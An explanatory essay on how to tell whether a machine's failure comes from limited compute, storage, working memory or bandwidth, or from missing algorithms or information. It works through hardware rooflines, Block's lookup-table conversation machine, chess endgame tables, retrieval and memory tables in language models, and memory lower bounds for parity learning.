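# Which limits on machine intelligence come from compute, memory and bandwidth rather than algorithms or information

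## How to tell which resource a limit comes from

Every computer has finite storage, working memory, bandwidth and processing speed, and a shortage of any of these can make it fail at a task. It can also fail because nobody knows a good method for the task or because its data lacks the necessary facts. Some problems are beyond any realistic machine, whatever its design. Identifying the cause matters because the remedies differ. For example, a larger data centre will not help a machine that has never received the relevant facts.

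### Hardware and language models

A processor does arithmetic, and memory holds the numbers it works on. Most large AI systems run on chips that do many calculations at once, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook that Google DeepMind engineers published in 2025, describes a TPU as a core attached to a stack of fast memory. The core multiplies matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A network connects the chips. The first and longest stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

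A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Compute, in the narrow sense, is the total number of FLOP a machine performs, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. (The Safety Report uses "compute" more broadly, for chips, software and data centres together.) Storage is the amount of data a machine can keep and look up later, and working memory is the amount it can hold and change while learning or solving a problem. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before the first data arrives, which more bandwidth does not shorten. Serial depth is the number of steps in a computation that must run one after another because each needs the result of the last. Adding parallel processors does not reduce it.

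A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the average of log 1/P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a token is one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the probability was one in a thousand. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time, over an enormous amount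 of text, to reduce the loss. Inference is the use of the finished model.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around a step called attention. For each token, the model computes how relevant each earlier token is, then mixes in the information it has computed about those tokens in proportion to their relevance. This lets the model link a pronoun late in a paragraph to a name near the beginning.

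An algorithm is a complete set of instructions for turning inputs into outputs. For a language model, that covers the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters and any search it performs while answering. Information is whatever in the data narrows down the answer. Claude Shannon measured it by surprise, using the same log 1/P that appears in the loss. Andrey Kolmogorov measured the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints the string.

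*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that both measures ignore the computation needed to extract the information. Its clearest example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string that looks random. Suppose the key has 200 bits. A machine with unlimited compute could try all 2^200 keys, find the one that reproduces the string so far, and predict the rest perfectly. A realistic machine could do no better than guess, if secure generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture. The string contains the information the machine needs, so the machine fails for lack of compute, although from the outside the failure looks exactly like a lack of data.

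### The test

We can test whether a resource limit causes a failure by removing that limit, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the failure disappears. Most of the difficulty is in holding everything else fixed.

Suppose a machine stores a billion names in no particular order, can check a million names a second, and has one second to find a given name. Reading the whole list takes 1,000 seconds, so in the worst case the machine fails. One engineer fixes this by installing a processor a thousand times faster, and concludes that the machine lacked speed. Another keeps the old processor and buys storage for an index, a second copy of the names in alphabetical order with the location of each one. The machine can now check the middle of the index, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. Halving a billion names 30 times leaves one, so the search takes about 30 checks,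 or 30 millionths of a second. This engineer concludes that the machine lacked storage. A third engineer then finds that the old disk already had enough empty space for the index, but nobody had written the program to build it.

When a program takes too long to search a list from top to bottom, one engineer might blame the processor, because a faster one would speed up the same program with the same storage. Another might blame the storage, because more of it would make room for an index, though the program would have to change to use one. Which diagnosis is right depends on whether holding the method fixed means keeping the same program, line for line, or allowing any method already known. The second meaning is usually more informative, since engineers rewrite their programs when the hardware changes. Under that meaning, storage was the cause if the disk was too full for an index. If the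 disk had room but nobody had thought of an index, the cause was the method.

Which resource sets the limit also depends on the task. Building the index means sorting a billion names, which takes roughly 30 billion comparisons, or more than eight hours at a million a second. This saves time overall only after about thirty worst-case searches. For a single search, sorting takes longer than checking every name, so the limit is processing speed. If the user wants a telephone number and the list holds only names, the limit is missing information, and none of the three engineers can help.

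### Four outcomes

If one resource becomes unlimited, the failure may disappear, another limit may take over, the unlimited resource may substitute for a scarce one, or nothing may change. The arithmetic of a single chip shows most of these outcomes. The textbook's chapter *All About Rooflines* describes three hardware limits: how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a chip can do per second, how many bytes it can move per second, and how many bytes it can hold. Computing time is FLOP divided by the chip's speed, and communication time is bytes divided by bandwidth. A chip can usually compute and move data at the same time, so a job takes about as long as the slower of the two.

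Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion FLOP per second in a common number format and moves about 3.35 trillion bytes per second between its memory and its processor. A job that needs one trillion FLOP and has to move 33.5 billion bytes would spend about 1 millisecond on arithmetic and 10 on moving data. If the two overlap fully, the job takes about 10 milliseconds. An infinitely fast processor would not shorten that, but unlimited bandwidth would cut it to 1 millisecond. Whether this removes the limit or only exposes the next one depends on how fast the job has to be. It would now meet a deadline of 2 milliseconds but still miss one of half a millisecond, because of the time spent on arithmetic.

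In this example bandwidth is the binding limit, meaning that it sets present performance and relaxing any other limit alone changes nothing. In economics, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) applied the same idea in *Growth Diagnostics*, arguing that governments should look for the most binding constraint on growth instead of working through a long list of reforms. They noted that even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may matter little, because a country would gain almost nothing from abolishing it if a lack of demand for investment is holding back its growth. Removing one distortion while others remain can also leave an economy worse off. This is mostly not a problem for computers, because a machine can leave extra memory unused.

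Bottou and Bousquet brought the same question into machine learning in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. They split a learning system's avoidable error into three parts. Approximation error arises because the family of functions the system can choose from does not contain the best one. Estimation error comes from having a finite number of examples, and optimisation error comes from stopping the search for good parameters early. The designer minimises the total error within a maximum number of examples and a maximum computing time. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the examples run out first. The designer can then reduce optimisation error to almost nothing, and more computing time would not help. If time runs out first, the problem is large-scale, and a less precise search can give a better result because it leaves time to process more examples. By this definition,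 a problem with a huge data set is still small-scale if there is computing time to spare.

The test can also be run in reverse, with unlimited examples and limited computing time. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) considers this case. If a method goes through the entire data set at every step, extra examples take extra time, and the designer may have to accept lower accuracy to use them. A stochastic method picks out examples at random as it goes, so the time per step does not depend on how many examples there are, and the designer should use as many as possible. The value of unlimited data therefore depends on the algorithm, much as the value of unlimited storage did in the example of the list of names.

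Substitution means making up for a shortage of one resource by using more of another. The index does this by using storage to save processing. A machine short of memory can do the reverse, discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) proves that, on a standard theoretical model of a computer, any computation of *t* steps can run in memory proportional to the square root of *t* log *t*. A computation of a trillion steps would then need memory on the order of millions of cells. It would take longer, because the machine may recompute the same work many times.

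Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, adding more of one input can keep raising output while the other stays fixed, but when σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates this limit for a model of research in which machines can do a share α of the tasks and only people can do the rest. With human labour L and σ below 1, research capacity under unlimited compute levels off at L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). If machines can do half of the tasks and σ is 0.5, unlimited compute multiplies the capacity of the human researchers by at most four. If machines can do nine tenths of the tasks, with the same σ, the maximum factor is 100.

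Such results depend heavily on σ, which is hard to estimate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds in its baseline model that compute and researchers' labour replace each other easily, but warns that compute may remain the binding limit if progress requires experiments at the scale of the largest models. It also helps to specify the kind of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for training and for running finished models as separate inputs, any of which could be in short supply.

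The test can miss a limit when two resources take equally long. Suppose the job on the H100 had to move only 3.35 billion bytes. Arithmetic and communication would then take about 1 millisecond each, so making only one of them instant would not shorten the job, while making both instant would finish it at once. It is therefore worth testing resources together as well as one at a time.

### Two thought experiments

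In the first thought experiment, the machine has unlimited storage and working memory and can move any amount of data instantly, but its processing is finite. In the second, its processing is unlimited too.

| Why the machine fails | Storage, memory and communication free | Processing free too |
|---|---|---|
| Too little storage, memory or bandwidth | Lifted, unless processing takes over | Lifted |
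| Too little processing for the known methods | Stays, except where free memory allows a faster known method | Lifted |
| The problem is intractable | Stays | Lifted |
| Nobody knows any program for the task | Stays | Stays |
| The information is missing | Stays | Stays |
| The problem is uncomputable | Stays | Stays |

When we test a limit by imagining unlimited storage, the storage must start empty except for the data the machine already had. If it came with answers that someone had already computed, the machine would also be getting the results of unlimited processing. Similarly, unlimited communication can link the existing processors but can't add new ones.

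An intractable problem is one that a machine could solve in principle, but at a cost that grows too fast with the size of the problem. The usual sign is exponential growth. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of looking for a mathematical proof by trying every string of 1,000 bits. There are 2^1000 of them, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before any computer got through the list. (A cleverer method may exist for that particular task. For some others, such as perfect play in a version of chess generalised to boards of any size, theorists have proved that the cost outgrows every polynomial, meaning every fixed power of the size.)

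Unlimited memory does not make intractable problems tractable, because using memory takes steps. Aaronson notes that a machine that runs for T steps can visit at most T memory cells, so it cannot use any more than that. Instant communication does not help either, because the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time is the same whether signals travel at the speed of light or infinitely fast. It can still make a great difference in practice, since a job can run a thousand times faster without its problem changing class. Aaronson adds that layout and signal speed can become vital when many processors work in parallel. The first experiment therefore removes many everyday limits but not intractability.

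The limit on processing is removed second, after the limit on memory, because memory would otherwise still constrain the machine. A machine with B bits of memory has only 2^B possible states, so after that many steps it must have either stopped or entered a loop. When both memory and processing are unlimited, exhaustive search becomes a good method. Serial depth also stops mattering, because a chain of steps that each take no time takes no time in total.

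*Unbounded analysis*, an essay on this kind of reasoning, uses chess as an example. In 1950 Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by following every legal sequence of moves to its end and choosing accordingly. The rules on draws make the number of sequences finite, so the program would work on a large enough computer, though no such computer could ever exist. Computers needed both better algorithms and faster hardware before Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but with unlimited processing Shannon's 1950 program would have been enough.

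Over a century earlier, in 1836, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because the moves do not follow from one another the way steps in arithmetic do. Unlimited computing power would not have helped Poe, because he had no program to run on it. Such computing power makes up for a missing algorithm when people know a slow method and lack only a fast one, but not when they cannot say even in principle what the program should do.

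Missing information remains a limit in both experiments. To see why, suppose two patients have identical medical records, but only one has a disease. A machine that sees only the records receives the same input for both patients, so it has no basis for answering differently, and if it gives a definite answer, it is wrong about one of them. *Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes* (2026) states the general result that when two cases with different correct answers look the same in the input, no machine can get both right, whatever its computational resources. The same effect keeps a language model's loss above some minimum, because a text often does not determine its next word.

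An uncomputable problem is one that no program can solve, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks for a single program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops. A program still running after 2^1000 steps may stop at the next one or never, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide every case. *Hypercomputer*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses that name for an imaginary device that could answer such questions, and considers it exceptionally unlikely that the physical universe contains one. Free processing means having what Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* describes, a machine that can perform any finite number of operations but not an infinite number.

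## Unlimited storage and the machine that looks answers up

A machine with enough storage could answer questions without working anything out, as long as someone had stored the answers beforehand. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds whole conversations by looking up its replies.

### Block's machine

The machine converses by typed messages for up to an hour. People can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences so far and types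 the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers.

The list would be very long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion strings of two words and about 10^4699 strings of a thousand words. Most of these are gibberish that the machine need not store. Block estimated the number of sensible conversations by supposing that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words (an arbitrary figure, as he admitted) and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He also described a smaller version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply to each remark. Only the person's 50 sentences then create new branches, so his figures would give about 10^750 conversations, still far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable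 universe.

With unlimited storage, the list could be any size, and finding an entry would take little processing. If the list is in alphabetical order, the halving search that found one name among a billion needs only about 15,600 checks to find one string among 10^4699. At a million checks a second, that would take about 0.016 seconds.

A machine with finite processing that starts with an empty store would never fill in more than a tiny fraction of the list. With unlimited processing it could generate every string at once, but it would still need a verifier, a procedure that judges whether a proposed answer is correct, to pick out the sensible replies. Block's programmers do this with their own imagination and judgement. The list would also lack anything that happened after they finished it, so, as Block accepted, his machine could not discuss the latest news unless the programmers kept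 updating it.

Block used the machine to attack the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity, yet he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

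Block answered the objection that nobody could build the machine by saying that he was testing a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, so the machine only had to be logically possible. Daniel Dennett suggested changing the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it replies sensibly while avoiding exponential growth in the resources it needs. Block thought this conceded his point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also found the condition unclear. A compact version of his machine might meet it if avoiding exponential growth means delaying it for long enough, and people might fail it if it means never facing such growth at all. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

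This dispute doesn't need to be settled here, because both sides can agree about the resources. A table can replace thinking during the conversation only if somebody did the thinking earlier, and open-ended conversation requires far too much thinking to do in advance. A real machine therefore has to compute good answers from a store much smaller than the list of all answers.

### Chess endgames

People have built such a table for chess positions with few pieces. An endgame table lists every legal position with up to a given number of pieces, counting the kings, and gives the result of each if both sides play perfectly. A program chooses its move by looking up the position that each possible move leads to. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, so a program that has them plays these endings without mistakes, including wins that take more than 500 moves.

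A program fills the tables by working backwards from all the checkmates. Any position from which the player to move can deliver checkmate is a win in one move. If every legal move in a position leads to a win for the opponent, the position is a loss. The program repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and whatever remains is a draw. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to fill the smaller tables first. The program can verify every entry using the rules of chess, so no person needs to judge any of them.

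| Pieces | Positions | Size in a widely used compressed format |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | about 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | about 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | about 18 terabytes |
| 8 | about 38,000 trillion | no complete table |

An earlier set of seven-piece tables, computed in Moscow in 2012, took 140 terabytes because it recorded the exact number of moves to checkmate. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred. The new piece can be one of ten kinds and stand on about 60 free squares, which gives 600 combinations, but the order in which we list the pieces doesn't matter, so for the seventh piece we divide by about five.

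The full game of chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions. Even if storage were free, a machine that solved a billion billion positions a second would need roughly a billion times the age of the universe to fill the table. Storage is the first obstacle to a table covering eight pieces, but processing time would stop the project long before it reached 32.

### Looking up text

Conversation has no rules a program could use to compute the right entries, so the nearest practical equivalent takes them from text people have already written. An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed the same preceding tokens in that text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built one from 5 trillion tokens.

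That text contains at least 2,000 trillion different n-grams, too many to list. Liu and colleagues instead store the text with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the computer can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The text and the array together take 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for 5 trillion tokens. To predict the next token, the model finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the stored text and checks what came after it there.

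In a test on new documents, with a store of 360 billion tokens, this method gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time. A model limited to runs of five tokens did so 29% of the time. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, this method did so more than 75% of the time. But half of all matches were no longer than about six tokens, because even a store of this size holds only fragments of a new text. Each further token multiplies the number of possible continuations, so matches lengthen slowly as the store grows.

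The store still helps a neural network. Liu and colleagues averaged its predictions with those of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, and measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. With 1.8 trillion tokens to look up, the model with 70 billion parameters improved from 4.65 to 3.95. The model with 13 billion parameters improved from 5.43 to 4.42, so on this measure it did better with the store than the larger model did alone, even though the larger model has more than five times as many parameters. The store may not help with writing, however, because in early trials it sometimes proposed completely irrelevant tokens, which made the text digress. It was also good at finishing names and set phrases but poor at supplying the first word of a name,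 which usually requires factual knowledge.

Retrieval systems search by meaning instead of exact wording. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and does the same with the question. The system scores each passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and the language model reads the passages with the highest scores. *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that could search 2 trillion tokens. With 25 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, the model performed about as well on a large collection of text. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) found that results kept improving as the datastore grew to 1.4 trillion tokens. On tasks that depend heavily on knowledge,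 a small model with the datastore beat a larger one without it.

A search may be unable to return a passage even though it is in the store. Suppose each vector is a single number, so that all the documents lie along a line. A positive question ranks them from the largest number down, and a negative one from the smallest up. A search for the best two documents can therefore return only the two at one end or the two at the other, however many there are in between. Longer vectors allow more combinations, but no fixed length allows every combination for every collection. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Their proof uses a grid with a row for each question and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it is not. The sign rank of the grid is the smallest rank (number of independent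 rows) of any grid of real numbers with the same pattern of signs. Each vector must contain at least as many numbers as the sign rank minus one, and whatever length is chosen, some grids need longer vectors.

Weller and colleagues also adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, to find how many documents they could represent before some pair became impossible to retrieve together. Extrapolating from small cases, they put the limit at about 500,000 documents for vectors of 512 numbers and 250 million for vectors of 4,096. In a separate test with 50,000 short documents and questions as simple as who likes a certain thing, leading embedding models found fewer than a fifth of the right documents in their top hundred results. Vectors as long as theirs should allow far better results, so the models' training must explain much of the failure. Unlimited storage would remove the mathematical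 limit, because every combination is possible when each vector has as many numbers as there are documents. The search would then need much more arithmetic, and someone would still have to train a model that produces the right vectors.

### How much a parameter holds

A language model also stores facts in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models could hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if they had seen each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated to be more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*,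 trained models on random strings, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. These models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two figures are compatible, because knowing a fact well enough to use it is harder than recognising a string.

A parameter usually takes up 16 bits, so a neural network stores text inefficiently. Reading from it also takes a lot of compute, because an ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token, at about two FLOP per parameter, even when the facts they hold are irrelevant to the text. Much recent work therefore tries to move some of this knowledge into tables where the model reads only a few rows at a time.

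### Tables inside a model

One design, the memory layer, compares the model's current state with a large set of learned keys and reads the values attached to the best matches. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Berges and colleagues in which models with memory layers outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces a simpler table called Engram. Engram turns the last two and the last three tokens into row numbers with a hash function, a fixed rule that scatters its inputs across the table. Different phrases sometimes land on the same row, so Engram uses several hash functions. The model then compares the rows with its current state and scales them down if they do not fit the context. In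 the paper's examples, the rows counted most at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great".

To test the design, Cheng and colleagues began with a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many parts (the experts) of which each token uses only a few. They removed 17 of its 72 selectable experts and used the freed parameters for a table with 5.7 billion parameters. They kept the total at 26.7 billion parameters and did not change the number active for each token or the training data. Accuracy rose more on the reasoning and mathematics tests than on the trivia test, although one would expect the table to help mainly with facts. It rose from 50.9% to 55.9% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 28.3% to 30.7% on the mathematics test MATH, and from 48.8% to 50.7% on the trivia test TriviaQA.

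Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table relieving the early layers of some work. An ordinary model may need about six layers to work out that the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" refer to one particular person. A model with the table can look this up and use the remaining layers for something else. Consistent with this, the state of the Engram model after 5 layers was most similar to that of the original model after about 12. When they switched off the table in the finished model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. This test may exaggerate how much the table contributes, because a model trained with a table may do badly without one for other reasons too. Still, the difference suggests that the table holds many of the facts and that the rest of the model does most of the reading.

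If the table helps reasoning by freeing layers, reasoning should stop improving once the table covers the common phrases, while knowledge should keep improving as the table grows. Cheng and colleagues made the table more than three times larger and changed nothing else. Scores rose by another 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on BBH, but did not improve on MATH and fell by 2.4 on the programming test HumanEval. They think the larger table needed more training.

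In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba ran a longer series, varying the number of entries in a similar table in multiples of the model's 250,000-token vocabulary. C-Eval consists of Chinese examination questions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Table size | Loss | C-Eval (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
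| No table | 1.585 | 66.9 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
| 20 × vocabulary | 1.553 | 71.8 | 65.1 | 37.4 |
| 50 × vocabulary | 1.541 | 72.1 | 64.0 | 37.3 |
| 100 × vocabulary | 1.534 | 73.8 | 63.1 | 37.0 |
| 200 × vocabulary | 1.526 | 74.9 | 63.0 | 35.3 |

The smallest table improved everything. Making it ten times larger kept lowering the loss and raising the C-Eval score, but the mathematics scores slipped back, and scores on English general knowledge tests barely changed after the first step. Differences of a point or two may be chance, but these results give no sign that ever larger tables would keep improving reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also varied how they split a fixed number of parameters between the table and the experts. They got the best results when the table had about a fifth to a quarter of the inactive parameters, and concluded that with too few experts left, memory could not replace the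 lost computation.

Kocur measured the exchange by training small models on Polish text from before 1918, with and without a table called Chorus, and working out how large an ordinary model would have to be to reach the same loss. When the table was about as large as the rest of the model, each of its parameters replaced at most a third of an ordinary one. For a model of 47 million parameters the figure was 0.27, and it fell to 0.03 when the table was made about 20 times larger. The model with the larger table had more than a billion parameters in all but did worse than an ordinary model with 107 million.

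Bad tuning can make tables look better than they are. When Kocur chose the best learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) separately for models with and without a table, the table's advantage shrank by 34% to 54%. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) reports more favourable results, but it used one training recipe for both kinds of model, so poor tuning may have inflated them. Its models use up to 797 gigabytes of n-gram counts, stored in the computer's ordinary memory. For each recent phrase, the model looks up which tokens most often come next and adds a mixture of its own vectors for those tokens to its input. Without the counts, models of up to a billion parameters would have needed 46% to 89% more compute to reach the same loss on text, but only 6% to 56% more to match the loss on questions and other tasks. A table parameter improves a model less than an ordinary parameter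 does, but tables may still be worthwhile because ordinary memory costs much less than GPU memory.

Developers already build models that keep some of their parameters in tables. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its main network and another 51 billion in tables held outside the main chips. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram tables at two of its layers.

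### Getting at a larger store

All this assumes that the model can read its table in time. Cheng and colleagues tested this by keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory rather than on the GPU, which slowed a model of 8 billion parameters by only 2.8%. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the computer can work them out as soon as it has the text and fetch the rows while the GPU is still processing the first layer. Fetching ahead would not work if the machine had to read one entry to find the next, because each fetch would have to wait for the one before. Liu and colleagues keep their text on disks, and a full prediction takes up to 200 milliseconds. A machine that waited that long before each token would write five tokens a second.

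Faster disks would shorten the wait, but any store takes up space, and no signal can cross it faster than light. If each bit needs a fixed volume, a store with a thousand times as many bits is at least ten times as wide, so light takes at least ten times as long to reach the most distant entry. Packing the bits more tightly helps only up to a point. According to the physics of black holes, the most information a region can hold grows with its surface area rather than its volume, so the width of a store packed to that limit grows with the square root of the number of bits.

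If each of the 10^4699 strings in Block's machine took up one cubic nanometre, the store would be about 10^1541 light-years across. The machine would need only 15,600 checks to find its reply, but for almost every check it would have to wait for a signal to cross a distance far greater than the observable universe. To answer within the hour, it would need instant access as well as unlimited storage, and physics rules out instant access even if there were room for the list.

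## Working memory and what can be learned or reasoned with it

Block's machine only reads from its store. A machine that works out an answer or learns from examples also needs working memory, to write down what it has found so far. A student in an open-book exam has the textbook as storage and scrap paper as working memory. When theorists measure how much memory a method needs, they usually count only working memory and assume that the machine can reread its input at any time. The minimum working memory a machine needs depends largely on whether that assumption holds.

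### Learning from examples that do not come back

Parity learning is the clearest case of a task at which a learner fails for lack of working memory. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved a theorem about this task, in which the learner has to find a secret string of *n* bits. Each example consists of a random string of *n* bits and one extra bit, which is 0 if the random string and the secret both have a 1 in an even number of places, and 1 otherwise. If the secret is 1011 and the random string is 1101, both have a 1 in the first and fourth places, so the extra bit is 0. The learner can always get a new example, but it can look at an old one again only if it has kept a copy.

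Each example is a linear equation in the bits of the secret, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The learner can solve the equations by using one to eliminate an unknown from the others and repeating this until only one unknown is left. About *n* examples are enough, but the learner has to store up to *n* equations of *n* bits each, or *n*² bits. A learner with very little memory can instead hold a single guess, test it on new examples until one contradicts it, and then move on to the next guess. This takes only slightly more than *n* bits of memory, but there are 2^*n* possible guesses, so it takes an exponential number of examples.

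Raz proved that any learner with less than *n*²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples to learn an *n*-bit secret. For a secret of 1,000 bits, *n*²/25 bits is 5 kilobytes. Storing the full set of equations takes 125 kilobytes, or about 31 kilobytes with a more compact method, and storing a single guess takes 125 bytes. The theorem describes how the requirements grow with *n*, so 5 kilobytes is the scale of the limit rather than an exact threshold. The theorem holds however much the learner computes between examples, so a faster processor would not help a learner below the limit. Another 120 kilobytes of memory would help, because the learner could then store all the equations and would no longer need exponentially many examples.

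The proof counts the states a memory can be in. In the simplest case, the learner's memory is just a list of equations about a secret of 1,000 bits. Before it reaches the answer, the learner must at some point hold exactly 200 independent equations. For any particular set of 200, a new example brings the learner closer to that set only if it is a combination of equations from the set and equations the learner already holds. The chance of this is at most 1 in 2^600, and it has to happen 200 times, so the chance that 200 given examples lead to that set is about 1 in 2^120,000. A memory of 5 kilobytes has 2^40,000 possible states. Even if every state stood for a different set of equations, the learner would almost certainly reach none of them before it had seen about 2^400 examples. A memory of 125 kilobytes has 2^1,000,000 states, which is too many for the argument to give any limit. Most of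 Raz's proof shows that learners that use their memory in other ways face a similar limit.

Raz also used the theorem to design a cipher that is secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power but limited memory. Two people who share a secret key of 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, could hide short messages from anyone with less than 500 gigabytes of memory. But encrypting each bit takes about 10 million steps.

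Rereading the examples helps the learner little. Lyu, Tal and colleagues (2023) proved in *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* that a learner that makes any fixed number of passes over the same examples still needs either memory proportional to *n*² or exponentially many examples, although the constants in their bound get worse very quickly with each pass. With *q* passes, memory proportional to *n*²/log *q* is enough. Memory proportional to *n* is enough if the number of passes grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*. Storage can therefore replace working memory in this task only if the learner has time to read the stored examples an enormous number of times.

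For many other tasks, a small memory limits a learner less. Wu, Wang and Deng (2026), in *The Cost of Working Memory in Streaming Mean Estimation*, studied a learner that estimates an average from noisy measurements of *d* numbers each. Storing a reasonably accurate answer takes a number of bits proportional to *d*. Computing it from close to the fewest possible measurements takes a number proportional to *d* log *d*, because the learner must also keep evidence that is still too weak to settle the answer. A learner with only enough memory for the answer needs about log *d* times as many measurements. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) lists other tasks with proven trade-offs between memory and examples, including linear regression.

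Large neural networks have enough memory to avoid the limit in Raz's theorem unless the secret is very long. As *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (2017) points out, such results apply to any learner with limited memory that takes its examples one by one, and training usually works through the data in small batches. But a network's parameters are part of its working memory during training. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 16 million bits, far more than the million bits needed to store the equations for a 1,000-bit secret. For a network with a trillion parameters, the bound applies only to secrets longer than about 20 million bits. Developers can also keep the training data and reuse it.

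Neural networks do badly at parity learning, even when they have plenty of memory. The usual explanation is that training adjusts the parameters using averages over many examples, and these averages look almost the same whatever the secret string is. That argument shows only that every such method fails on some secret. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that, for any fixed secret with enough 1s, a standard form of training fails to teach a network with one hidden layer anything useful. A program that solves the equations succeeds with the same examples and less memory, so the failure here comes from the training method.

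### Redoing work to save memory

Raz's learner is limited because it can't reread earlier examples. A machine that can reread its input can discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Ryan Williams uses this to simulate a computation of *t* steps in memory proportional to √(*t* log *t*).

In 1975, Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that any computation of *t* steps can be done with memory proportional to *t*/log *t*, and for 50 years nobody found a much better general method. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps needs 25 billion memory cells with their method and about 6 million with Williams's.

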